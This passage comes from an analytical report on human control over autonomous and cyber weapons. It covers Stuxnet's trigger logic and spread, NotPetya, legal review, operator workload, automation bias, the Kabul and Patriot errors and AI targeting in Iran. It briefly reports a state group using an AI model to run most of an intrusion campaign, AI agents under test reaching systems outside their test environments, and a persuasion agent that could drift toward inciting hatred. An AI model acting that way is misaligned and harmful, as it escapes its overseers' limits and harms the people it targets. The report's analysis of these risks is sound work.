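| A visible place | Its makers and its victims may not know where it is | What does it report, to whom, and from which machines? |
| Recall by radio, if there is a link | Copies with no connection may never receive the order | Who can revoke it, and which copies would the order reach? |

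This contrast has exceptions. An army can load the same faulty software onto a thousand drones, while a program that runs on only one model of industrial controller may have very few targets. A program can also break physical things. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), a control-system specialist's analysis of Stuxnet, distinguishes between the computers through which such an attack spreads, the industrial controllers it manipulates and the equipment it damages. Rating the Stuxnet-like agent as virtual therefore correctly describes how it moves but not what it destroys, and a reviewer should record the two separately.

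### Stuxnet's trigger

Stuxnet had at least two main versions, and both tried to damage the fast-spinning rotors of uranium centrifuges at Natanz, in Iran. The older version interfered with valves to raise the gas pressure, and the later one changed the rotors' speed. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, which the American security company issued in its final form in February 2011, describes what the later version did once it reached a computer that engineers used to program Siemens controllers:

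1. It checked for one particular model of controller with a particular communications module.
2. It counted the attached frequency converters, which set the speed of motors, and continued only if it found at least 33 from two manufacturers, one in Tehran and one in Finland.
3. It monitored the converters until they had run at between 807 and 1,210 Hz for about 13 days.
4. It waited two more hours, then set them to 1,410 Hz for 15 minutes.
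5. About 27 days later it slowed them to 2 Hz and brought them back up to 1,064 Hz, over 50 minutes.

The 13 days come from a counter in the code. It started at 1,187,136, had to reach 2,299,104, and could rise by at most 60 a minute:

(2,299,104 − 1,187,136) ÷ 60 ≈ 18,533 minutes ≈ 12.9 days

Langner's highest rotor speed, 84,600 revolutions per minute, matches Symantec's figure (1,410 × 60 = 84,600). This agreement makes it fairly certain what the code would do to a plant that met its conditions.

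It was harder to tell which plant was the target. Water systems and gas pipelines also use frequency converters, and Symantec's summary still described the likely target as something like a gas pipeline or power plant. A reviewer of a similar program should therefore ask which civilian installations could meet every condition for sabotage, and have someone test the program on the closest matches. The 13-day wait helps here because a factory that ran its motors at the same frequency only briefly would not have set off the sabotage.

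### How far it spread

By 29 September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet. Roughly 60% were in Iran, but the infected computers had internet addresses in more than 155 countries. Symantec could count only computers that contacted Stuxnet's servers, so the true number was probably higher.

Each copy also kept a record of the computers it had passed through. Symantec used these records, from the samples it collected, to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations with a presence in Iran. The code spread this far despite some built-in limits. For example, a copy on a USB drive deleted itself after infecting three computers.

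Symantec calls the infections outside the target "collateral damage" and thinks they were probably unintentional, though it allows that the attackers may have accepted them as necessary. Langner is more certain that the attackers expected them. In his account, Stuxnet spread over local networks and on USB drives and never searched for random addresses. Contractors who worked at Natanz carried it to their other clients, some of which had remote connections to offices abroad. He rejects the popular story that a programming error let Stuxnet escape from Natanz onto the internet, because an infected controller did not contain the parts needed to infect a laptop.

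Infected computers sent their names and addresses back to the attackers' servers, which Langner takes as evidence that the attackers anticipated the spread and wanted to track it. These reports show that the attackers could have known about the spread, at least once it had begun. If the law of proportionality applied, what they could have known would matter more than whether they wanted the spread, because the rule concerns the civilian harm an attacker expects.

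### What its makers could still control

Stuxnet only partly fits the expert study's description of a cyber-attack agent that its makers cannot control after release. Infected computers with an internet connection contacted two servers, in Malaysia and Denmark, from which the attackers could send new code. Infected computers on the same local network could then pass updates to one another. In August 2010 Iran's national telecommunications provider blocked connections to the servers, and the attackers lost what online control they had.

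Even before August 2010, the attackers could not have called off the attack on controllers that Stuxnet had already infected. Langner found nothing in the code that could disable it on those controllers. The attackers could have tried to stop infecting more controllers, but engineers at Natanz would have had to reload the infected ones with legitimate code. Langner notes that the attackers would have had to contact Natanz or Tehran to get this done.

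Stuxnet also had an expiry date. It would not infect a computer whose clock was past 24 June 2012, and an earlier version had stopped in July 2009. The date limited the spread, but a controller infected before then could keep damaging centrifuges. A reviewer who sees an expiry date in a specification should ask which part of the program it stops and what happens on a computer whose clock is wrong.

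The attackers would also have struggled to find out what they had achieved, whereas an aircraft can photograph the crater after a missile strike. Stuxnet suspended the controller's normal program while it changed the centrifuges' speed, so any screen that took its readings from the controller would have kept showing the earlier, normal speeds. Langner estimates that well over half the development cost went into hiding the attack. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* considers a possible loss of about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly six groups of 164 and more than a tenth of the peak number installed. The estimate relies on inspection reports, and Langner points out that the problems visible in the 2009 reports could have had another cause, since nobody outside knew how many controllers Stuxnet had infected.

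### NotPetya

NotPetya, a destructive program released in June 2017, spread in a similar way but had no narrow trigger. The attackers hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used for taxes. It then moved through company networks using stolen passwords and a hacking tool leaked from the US National Security Agency. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military, but Russia denies responsibility.

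Many of the infected networks extended well beyond Ukraine. NotPetya disabled computers at the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and even Rosneft, a Russian state oil company. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but victims could not recover their files by paying.

| | Stuxnet (later version) | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
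| How it spread | Local networks, USB drives and contractors | A software update, then company networks |
| What triggered the damage | One configuration of industrial equipment, after about 13 days | Almost any vulnerable Windows computer, usually within an hour |
| Known damage outside the target | Mostly the work of finding and removing it | Lost data and stopped business in many countries |

Stuxnet and NotPetya both spread through trusted connections beyond the country where the attackers released them, but only NotPetya did serious damage wherever it arrived. A precise trigger like Stuxnet's can therefore limit damage without limiting spread. NotPetya's makers could have been more selective. The Slovak security company ESET found that the backdoor the attackers had built into M.E.Doc could read each company's tax number, which would have let them tell companies apart.

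Wide spread also makes small errors in a trigger more serious. If a program reaches N computers and its trigger fires wrongly on a fraction f of them, the expected number of computers it damages by mistake is:

D = N × f

A program that reaches 100,000 computers with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 will wrongly attack 10 of them on average (D = 10). A munition with the same error rate that scans 20 objects has a 0.2% chance of attacking the wrong one, and it cannot attack a second. So a program that spreads freely needs a much more accurate trigger than a munition to be equally safe.

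NotPetya spread so fast that people had little chance to intervene. Andy Greenberg, who investigated it for Wired, reported that it brought down the network of one large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds. Researchers soon discovered that a file with a particular name would stop it from damaging a computer, but this protected only computers where someone had already created the file. Stuxnet had a similar marker, a stored value that Symantec thinks may have meant "do not infect". A weapon's makers could use such a marker to exclude hospitals or their own systems, as long as they can install it there without revealing the operation.

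NotPetya's use of a leaked American tool also shows that others can reuse a cyberweapon. Physical weapons seldom carry this risk to the same degree, since a missile destroys itself on impact while a program leaves behind copies that others can study. Langner warned in 2013 that attackers without a state's resources could adapt Stuxnet's methods to power plants and other civilian targets.

### When a cyber operation is an attack

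The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply mainly to "attacks". Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". An operation that breaks centrifuges fits this definition even if the attacker only sends data, because an act can be violent through its effects. Lawyers disagree about whether an operation counts as an attack if it stops a computer from working without physically damaging it.

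The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, which a group of international lawyers published in 2017, treats a cyber operation as an attack if it is reasonably expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. Most of the group thought that a loss of function counts as damage if the owner has to replace physical parts. The group was divided over whether having to reinstall the operating system is enough. The ICRC takes the broader view that an operation designed to disable a computer or network is an attack. France holds a similar position, while Israel has said that only expected physical damage counts.

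This difference would decide how the law treats an operation like NotPetya, which forced Maersk to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers, most of them physically undamaged. On the ICRC's view, a military operation with these expected effects is an attack, so its planners must distinguish civilian companies from military objectives. On Israel's view, it may not be an attack, and the planners would have only more general duties, such as taking constant care to spare civilians. The ICRC's broader view is more convincing for a shipping company or a hospital, because customers and patients suffer in much the same way whether a computer needs a new part or new software. Its opponents worry that ordinary disruption, such as jamming a television station, would then count as an attack.

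The law also bans indiscriminate attacks, including those whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. According to the *Tallinn Manual*, a program like Stuxnet that spreads widely through civilian systems but damages only specific enemy equipment does not breach this ban. On this reading, a precise enough trigger can make up for uncontrolled spread.

These rules apply only during an armed conflict. It is doubtful whether one existed between Iran and those behind Stuxnet. In peacetime, the main questions would be whether the operation was an unlawful use of force or violated Iran's sovereignty.

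### Whether rules on autonomous weapons cover software

An operation can be an attack even if the program that carries it out does not count as an autonomous weapon. The American directive excludes cyber weapons, but the ICRC's definition, which refers to sensors, a target profile and force, is more open to interpretation. Stuxnet's checks on the controller and its converters worked much like a sensor and a target profile, and breaking a rotor is plausibly a use of force. But "sensor" normally means a device that measures its surroundings, and deleting a company's files is hard to describe as force.

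A 2024 working draft from the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons described such a weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components. Someone could argue that a program meets this description by being both the weapon and the technology. Governments seem unlikely to accept this by implication, since many keep their cyber capabilities secret and have negotiated over cyber operations in other forums.

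Software is still subject to legal review. Additional Protocol I requires its parties to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", a category broader than most definitions of an autonomous weapon. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its air force has required legal reviews of cyber capabilities since 2011. A reviewer can therefore ask the questions about triggers, expiry and revocation whether or not the program counts as an autonomous weapon.

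### AI agents in cyber operations

Unlike Stuxnet, which followed steps that its makers had written in advance, newer agents built on language models can choose many of their own steps. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. By Anthropic's own estimate, the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and people intervened at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign. The purpose was espionage, so the case does not show that armed forces use such agents to destroy things.

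There is some evidence that militaries are interested in offensive agents. Forbes reported the same month that US Cyber Command had signed a contract worth up to $12.6 million with Twenty, a start-up developing AI for offensive cyber operations. The contract does not show what the agents can do or how much of their activity a person approves.

An agent of this kind is harder to review than Stuxnet in one respect, because nobody can read a complete list of its trigger conditions in the code. The reviewer has to examine what it can reach, including the networks, passwords and software tools its operators give it. It may be easier to stop if it depends on a model that runs on a company's servers, because the company can cut off access, as Anthropic did when it banned the accounts involved. This does not work on an agent that carries its own model. In 2026 some AI agents under test reached computer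 systems outside their test environments, so a reviewer should have someone try to break a boundary before relying on it.

### The persuasion agent

The "cogwar" agent in the expert study is virtual in a different way, because it targets people's beliefs. Its operator gives it instructions in ordinary language, and it joins online communities and writes each user a personal message.

Some questions about weapons apply directly to an agent that runs an influence campaign, such as who chooses the audience, who approves the messages and when the campaign ends. These questions are more urgent because the agent learns from people's reactions. The operator may ask the agent to spread doubts about an enemy government, and the agent may discover that inciting hatred of a minority works better. The operator also could not fully recall the campaign, because people who believed the story may keep repeating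 it after the agent's accounts are shut down.

Human control nevertheless seems the wrong main test. Suppose an army replaced the agent with a thousand officers who wrote every false message themselves and could stop at any moment. Human control would be nearly complete, yet the campaign would still deceive large numbers of citizens, which was one of the experts' main objections. More control over an anti-radar munition can prevent it from hitting the wrong thing, but much of the persuasion agent's harm comes from doing exactly what its operators intend.

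The law of armed conflict also treats propaganda differently. It generally permits armies to deceive the enemy and try to influence civilians, but forbids threats of violence meant mainly to terrorise them. Other rules prohibit incitement to genocide. Persuasion alone is not an attack, so proportionality does not limit it. Rules on foreign election interference, freedom of thought and deceptive online accounts address the objection more directly. An official assessing such an agent should first decide whether the campaign would be permissible if people ran it, then ask what changes when software runs it.

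### The feeling of being in the machine

The second meaning of embodiment applies mostly to physical systems. Many pilots of short-range attack drones wear goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. Researchers at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, have tested whether this kind of immersion, or steering with the body, helps people fly.

In *Embodied Flight with a Drone* (2017), Cherpillod, Mintchev and Floreano used a simulator in which the pilot lies face down with arms outstretched and steers by tilting both hands. The pilot sees the flight through goggles, feels air from a fan and tilts with the platform. Forty people completed the experiment, half with this machine and half with an ordinary remote control. After nine minutes of training, each flew a simulated drone through 84 points in the sky.

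Depending on the steering method, the tilt of the hands or control stick set either the angle at which the drone tilted or how fast it rotated.

| Control | Input sets the drone's angle | Input sets the drone's rotation speed |
|---|---|---|
| Body | 97.3% | 63.2% |
| Remote control | 71.1% | 74.7% |

A pass through the centre of a point scored 100%, and the score fell along a bell-shaped curve to 1% at a distance of 38.4 metres. If d is the distance in metres, the score is approximately:

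S = e^(−d²/320)

A score of 97.3% means a miss of about 3 metres, and 71.1% means about 10 metres. Body control was much more accurate when the hands set the drone's angle, but had the lowest average score of all when they set its rotation speed. Goggles and body movement alone do not improve steering, so a reviewer should ask for results from the exact control scheme operators will use.

The researchers also let one 22-year-old man with no experience fly a real drone for five minutes. He steered it repeatedly around two balloons and rated his sense of control over its path 6 out of 7. Whenever the drone went below 20 metres, software pushed it back up, and he was not aware that he had kept trying to descend. This is an anecdote from one participant, but it is a good reason not to accept an operator's feeling of control as evidence of control.

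This kind of immersion also needs a fast link. Cherpillod and colleagues took 50 milliseconds as the longest acceptable video delay and achieved 48. A geostationary satellite link is far too slow, so a Reaper crew using one could not have the same experience.

*The Impact of Virtual Reality and Viewpoints* (Macchini, Lortkipanidze and colleagues, 2021) separated the effect of goggles from that of the camera's position. Thirty people watched a simulated drone, once on a screen and once through virtual-reality goggles, and moved their bodies as if they were flying it. Some saw the view from the drone, some from just behind it and some from the ground.

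Goggles raised the feeling of being present in the scene by 45% for participants who saw the drone's own view and by 40% for those who saw the view from just behind it. The goggles had no significant effect on the feeling of being the drone. Among people wearing goggles, that feeling was 83% stronger with the drone's view than with a view from the ground. The drone followed a fixed route whatever the participants did, so the experiment measured their feelings and movements but not their steering.

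Neither experiment measured judgement about force, because no participant had to identify a target, notice a civilian or decide whether to call off an attack. Immersion might help a pilot notice a person beside a vehicle, or it might make the pilot too absorbed in flying to see them. To find out, researchers could give pilots the same simulated attack with and without goggles, have a civilian appear at different moments, and compare how often the pilots abort in time.

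## Judging whether the person in control can decide

An operator can have a fast link, a clear picture and a working abort command and still have little control over an attack. The law requires a person to judge whether the target is a military objective and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. An officer who approves the hundredth target of a shift only because the software seemed right about the first ninety-nine has made neither judgment. A reviewer therefore has to check whether the person can make the decision as well as carry it out.

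| What to check | What to ask | How a person at the controls can still lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant information | Can the person see the evidence for and against the attack, and how old it is? | The screen shows a match but not the date of the satellite image behind it |
| Time | How many seconds does the person have for each decision on a busy day? | Targets arrive faster than anyone can read the files |
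| Competence | Does the person know how the system goes wrong? | The crew has practised spotting threats but not false alarms |
| Authority to refuse | Can the person say no without a penalty? | Officers must justify every refusal but no approvals |
| A way to stop the attack | Does the abort command reach the weapon in time? | The command works in tests but fails under jamming |

A strength in one row does not make up for a gap in another. Having an hour to decide does little to help an officer if the file is ten years out of date. Authority to refuse is the easiest condition to overlook, because a weapon's specification does not describe it. A reviewer can ask how often operators have refused and what happened to them afterwards.

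### How many vehicles one operator can handle

One common way to save personnel is to give each operator several vehicles. Michael Goodrich, Dan Olsen and Jacob Crandall, computer scientists at Brigham Young University in the United States, developed a simple estimate of the limit in the early 2000s. It uses the neglect time (NT), which is how long a vehicle can be left alone before it needs attention, and the interaction time (IT), which is how long the operator then spends on it. Each vehicle goes through a cycle of NT + IT, and the operator can fit (NT + IT) ÷ IT interactions into one cycle. The largest number of vehicles is therefore:

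N = NT/IT + 1

If a drone can fly alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, one operator can handle N = 60/20 + 1 = 4 drones. The operator attends to each in turn and finishes with the fourth just as the first needs attention again.

This works only if the drones need attention one at a time. If all four need it at once, the last one waits 60 seconds. The operator also has no spare time, so a single 40-second interaction delays every later one.

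A queueing model shows how quickly waits build up. Suppose the times vary randomly around the same averages of 60 and 20 seconds (both following an exponential distribution), and the operator helps the drones in the order they need it.

| Drones | Chance that a drone has to wait | Average wait, counting those with none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 seconds |
| 2 | 25% | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 47% | 12 seconds |
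| 4 | 65% | 21 seconds |

With four drones, the average wait is longer than the 18 seconds the short-range attack drone needs for its final approach. An operator supervising four of them would often turn to one after it had already struck. Whether a wait matters depends on what the drone does in the meantime, since a Reaper that circles for an extra 21 seconds only burns fuel.

The formula also leaves out the time an operator needs to work out what has happened since last looking at a vehicle. In 2008, Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added several kinds of waiting time to the formula, and their estimates of how many drones one person could control fell by up to 67%. The largest cause was operators losing track of the situation and not noticing that a vehicle needed attention.

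Practical results support this. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people worked effectively with two drones when there was a lot to control, while even experienced operators struggled with three in complex settings. In the paper's own simulated search for missing people, software flagged possible victims and a person had to confirm each one, partly because such software mistakes rocks and tree limbs for people. In a preliminary trial, operators felt pressed to answer the drones' many alerts and often missed important messages in another tab. An armed version of this task would have the same problem, and the consequences would be worse when the software mistook something for a target.

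### Seconds available for each approval

A similar calculation applies to people who approve targets but fly nothing. If R reviewers are on duty for H hours and the software proposes N targets, the average time for each is:

s = 3,600 × R × H / N seconds

Three reviewers who split 300 proposals over a 12-hour shift have about seven minutes for each. If new software raises the number of proposals to 3,000, they have about 43 seconds for each, or 22 seconds if meetings, breaks and reports take up half the shift.

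N has to be the number of proposed targets, because reviewers also spend time on those they reject. If two people must check each target independently, the time for each check is halved. The result is an average, and targets often arrive in bursts, so anyone assessing the system should ask for the figure for the busiest hour as well as for the whole day.

### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

One of the best-known mistakes of the American drone programme happened even though people had plenty of time and were in control throughout. On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Three days later, a Reaper crew fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. People, not software, chose the car. They had watched its driver, an aid worker called Zemari Ahmadi, for about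 eight hours before they decided that he was a bomber.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led the official review. He interviewed 29 people and blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported from his briefing that ground intelligence was not available and that the strike cell directing the attack was tracking several vehicles and threats at once.

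| What the strike cell saw | What it assumed | What was there |
|---|---|---|
| A white Corolla | The car that intelligence had linked to a planned attack | An aid worker's car |
| A stop at a suspected Islamic State location and the handover of a computer bag | A bomb, since the airport bomber had used a computer bag | An ordinary computer bag |
| Men loading containers | Explosives | Water, according to a New York Times investigation |
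| A courtyard | No civilians near the car | Several children, one of them visible on video two minutes before launch |

Each observation in the table fits an innocent explanation just as well, but the strike cell treated each as further evidence against Ahmadi. The child was visible early enough for the crew to hold its fire, but by then the people watching the screen were looking for a bomber. Said told reporters that the child was easy to miss unless someone was looking for one.

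Said did not think it was fair to judge the strike cell by his own hindsight. Coffee or Die's *'Evidence of a Child' Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* quotes him as saying he had "the luxury of time" to study the data for weeks, while the strike cell had hours. But the cell had eight hours, far longer than most operators get, so lack of time explains the mistake less than the fact that nobody had the job of arguing that Ahmadi might be harmless. Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that Said recommended, among other things, a cross-check of how a strike cell interprets what it sees.

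Outsiders can test little of this account. The Intercept (2021) notes that the public received a one-page summary, while the full report remains secret. The New York Times had to sue to obtain 66 redacted pages of a separate Central Command investigation, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023). Said's investigation found no violation of the law of war, and he warned against drawing conclusions about other strikes from one carried out so quickly and under such danger. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* objects that the whole programme relies on the methods that failed in Kabul. This objection is persuasive for strikes that depend on watching a stranger's behaviour from above, because aerial video rarely shows what is in a bag.

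### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks incoming aircraft and missiles, classifies them and can fire automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

On the night of 22 March, a battery's computer classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radar missile diving at the battery. The Tornado did not answer the electronic challenge that identifies friendly aircraft, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen. The British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the computer's criteria for such missiles were too broad. It also found that the crew's training had emphasised quick reactions and trust in the system, and covered too little about how to recognise false alarms. If the crew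 had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

On 2 April, a Patriot system mistook an American Navy Hornet for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a commander ordered the launchers to be ready but gave no order to fire. The system was in automatic mode and launched as soon as the launchers were ready.

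Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe the losses of the Tornado and the Hornet as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado approved the attack, while the crew that shot down the Hornet may not have known that an attack was about to begin. Both crews could have intervened in theory. John Hawley, an American army psychologist who studied Patriot crews after the war, concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

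The Kabul strike cell had eight hours, but it held on to its own mistaken interpretation for too long and killed Ahmadi. The crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a computer's mistaken interpretation within a minute, and more time would probably have saved the aircraft. A reviewer who knows only that "a human decided" cannot tell which of these kinds of failure to expect.

### Experiments on automation bias

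Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable, and it can be just as deadly. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's computer had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under stress.

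Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily people change their minds on advice. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After each answer, a supposed teammate, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, usually offered an identification, which was right or wrong at random. The participant could then keep the first answer or switch. The researchers also told participants that the teammate had either been tested extensively or was still being tested.

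People who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25% for people with some knowledge and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that more knowledge corrects this. Harder rounds also made people more likely to switch.

This is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because switching is an error only if the advice is wrong. The participants also found the task very difficult, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is nearly guessing can reasonably take advice from a source that claims extensive testing.

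The 2026 study separates good advice from bad. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets' results with those of 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey, using only the easier rounds, in which people could check the answer themselves.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 52% | 77% |
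| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched when the AI advice was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The adjusted figures are more useful to a weapons reviewer than the rates of 9.0% and 3.9%, because those rates are calculated from totals that include rounds with correct advice. The adjusted figures mean that cadets followed wrong advice about one time in twelve, even though the visible evidence contradicted it. The estimate allows for differences in practice scores, knowledge of AI, age and sex.

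The last row probably overstates algorithm aversion. The 702 members of the public would have had about 1,580 easier rounds with AI advice (702 × 5 × 0.45), so the paper's count of 1,592 seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. If so, people who were right at first and kept their answer when the AI agreed were counted as rejecting correct advice.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training in military decisions and AI made them more careful, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the two surveys took place three years apart. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser had been extensively tested, but it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible if the claim about testing is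 true. In the experiment, however, the claim was no guide to accuracy, because the advisers described as well tested were also right or wrong at random.

Real operators may be more prone to automation bias than these participants. Everyone in both studies had to commit to an answer before hearing the advice, which researchers recommend as one way to reduce blind trust. Software that proposes targets usually shows the officer its answer first. Real software is also right more often than the advice in these studies, and Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation errors with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones. The studies also couldn't measure what people overlook when a system raises no alert.

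Interfaces can also remove a choice altogether. In *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Everyone saw six possible actions, but for some groups the AI greyed out all but four, two or one. The correct action was always available, so people with only one choice did best. They also felt less autonomy and found the task less meaningful, and both effects grew as the experiment went on. They could not have corrected the AI if it had been wrong. When a weapon's screen offers only "approve", its operator makes no decision, however accurate the weapon is.

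### Target-recommendation software in the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, is the best-known software of this kind. It combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports, flags possible targets, and gives a commander options for attacking them. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) explains that users can question it in ordinary language, a function that Anthropic's Claude supplied at the time. Before the war, a team of 20 using Maven did targeting work that had taken about 2,000 people in 2003, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. This comparison of team sizes is little guide to how many mistakes the smaller team made.

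The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Official statements about the role of AI are short. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said that American forces had hit more than 5,500 targets and that AI tools could cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. He also said, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) notes that he named no system. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) lists more than 13,000 targets by 6 April. On 8 April General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that over 4,000 of these had emerged during the fighting, according to LatestLY.

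Other well-known figures come from the press. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* (2026) credits Maven with more than 1,000 strike options on the first day. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) repeats a Washington Post report that American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, thanks in part to AI. Options are not the same as strikes, and neither figure shows how many strikes began with a suggestion from Maven. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Newsmax on how Maven had performed.

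The strike figures give a rough idea of the time available, if each target needed one review and the reviewers did nothing else.

| Reviewers on duty at any time | 1,000 targets in 24 hours (press figure) | 13,000 targets in 38 days (official figure) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 5 | 7 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 84 minutes |

The number of reviewers is not public, so the pace of the strikes alone cannot show that people approved them carelessly. The true review times could be shorter, because reviewers also look at targets they reject, or longer, because planners may have studied many first-day targets for months.

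The arithmetic does undermine one popular claim. *AI-enabled war on Iran*, an opinion article in Pakistan Observer that credits Wikipedia, describes a cell of 20 people approving 80 targets per officer per hour, or about 45 seconds for each. At that rate, the cell would approve 1,600 targets an hour and finish the first day's 1,000 in less than 40 minutes, so the figure could at most describe a peak or a test. The article also puts the total at over 15,000 by the thirteenth day, almost three times the official count from the day before. Similar reports about other software should also be read with care. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each target proposed by a system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think the claim of a few seconds' review is probably incorrect, and attribute the controversial strikes to the levels of confidence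 that commanders were willing to accept.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that a strike on the first day of the war hit a girls' elementary school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. Media reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, so it remains unclear whether Maven proposed the school as a target or what its reviewers saw. If the intelligence was out of date, more time would have helped only if someone had used that time to look for a newer source.

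Former officials disagree about the main danger. Steven Feldstein, once a deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each target and that mistakes will follow. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on civilian harm, said this harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. Software that copies existing practice can repeat this error faster, and militaries rarely ask developers for features that would prevent it. The Kabul strike supports Lewis's view, because the strike cell made this kind of mistake without such software.

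Speed can also protect people. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, an American general credits AI with getting threat warnings to aircrews in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. But faster warnings don't justify rushing decisions about targets, because a wrongly identified target can get a family killed, while a false warning may just send a crew on a detour.

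Evidence that such software reduces civilian harm is scarce. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found none in the early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and reported that harm increased after its introduction. This does not prove that AI caused the increase, especially as the United States had loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017.

### Whether such systems undercut moral judgement

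Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, sees a problem beyond overworked reviewers. In a 2021 article on AI weapons and meaningful human control, she argues that working with these systems weakens the moral judgement the human is there to provide. Software turns people and places into data, so the officer sees a pattern to classify and may never consider whether to kill someone. It works faster than anyone can deliberate, and its apparent expertise makes disagreement feel unreasonable. People who seldom exercise moral judgement may also become worse at it. On this view, having a person in the loop can make an attack look like a moral decision even when nobody has made one.

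Schwarz and Neil Renic developed part of the argument in a 2023 article on systematic killing. They accept that armies killed people in impersonal, bureaucratic ways long before AI, but think that autonomous weapons make this worse. That history makes it hard to blame the software alone. The Kabul strike cell was watching ordinary video when it reduced a man to a list of suspicious movements. A good program might have helped, for example by flagging the child.

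The usual reply is that armies can restore judgement through training, better interfaces and a slower tempo. The West Point results give some support to training, but only for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones, which was the cadets' task. The cadets did not have to judge whether an attack was worth the civilian deaths it would cause, and a person could become excellent at spotting the machine's mistakes without ever considering that question.

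Interface design can do more, because it determines what the officer has to think about. A screen could require the officer to enter their own assessment before it showed the machine's, and it could display the age of each piece of evidence and the strongest reason not to attack. The officer could also have to estimate how many civilians are present, so that they could not approve a target without considering them. Schwarz could rightly object that this estimate is still only a number on a screen, but proportionality has always required commanders to weigh lives they cannot see against a military advantage, and an estimate at least makes those lives part of the decision.

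Armies buy this software to be fast, which is the objection to a slower tempo, but speed matters most for targets that will soon move or fire. By Caine's figures, up to about 9,000 of the 13,000 targets in Iran were not of that kind. An extra ten-minute check of each would have taken 1,500 hours, or about 39 hours a day over the 38-day campaign, which five more people could have covered in eight-hour shifts. The estimate is crude, and a target found to be doubtful would take longer than ten minutes. But buildings such as schools do not move, and an army that can strike 13,000 targets can assign five more people to check what is inside them.

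## Applying the rival standards of human control

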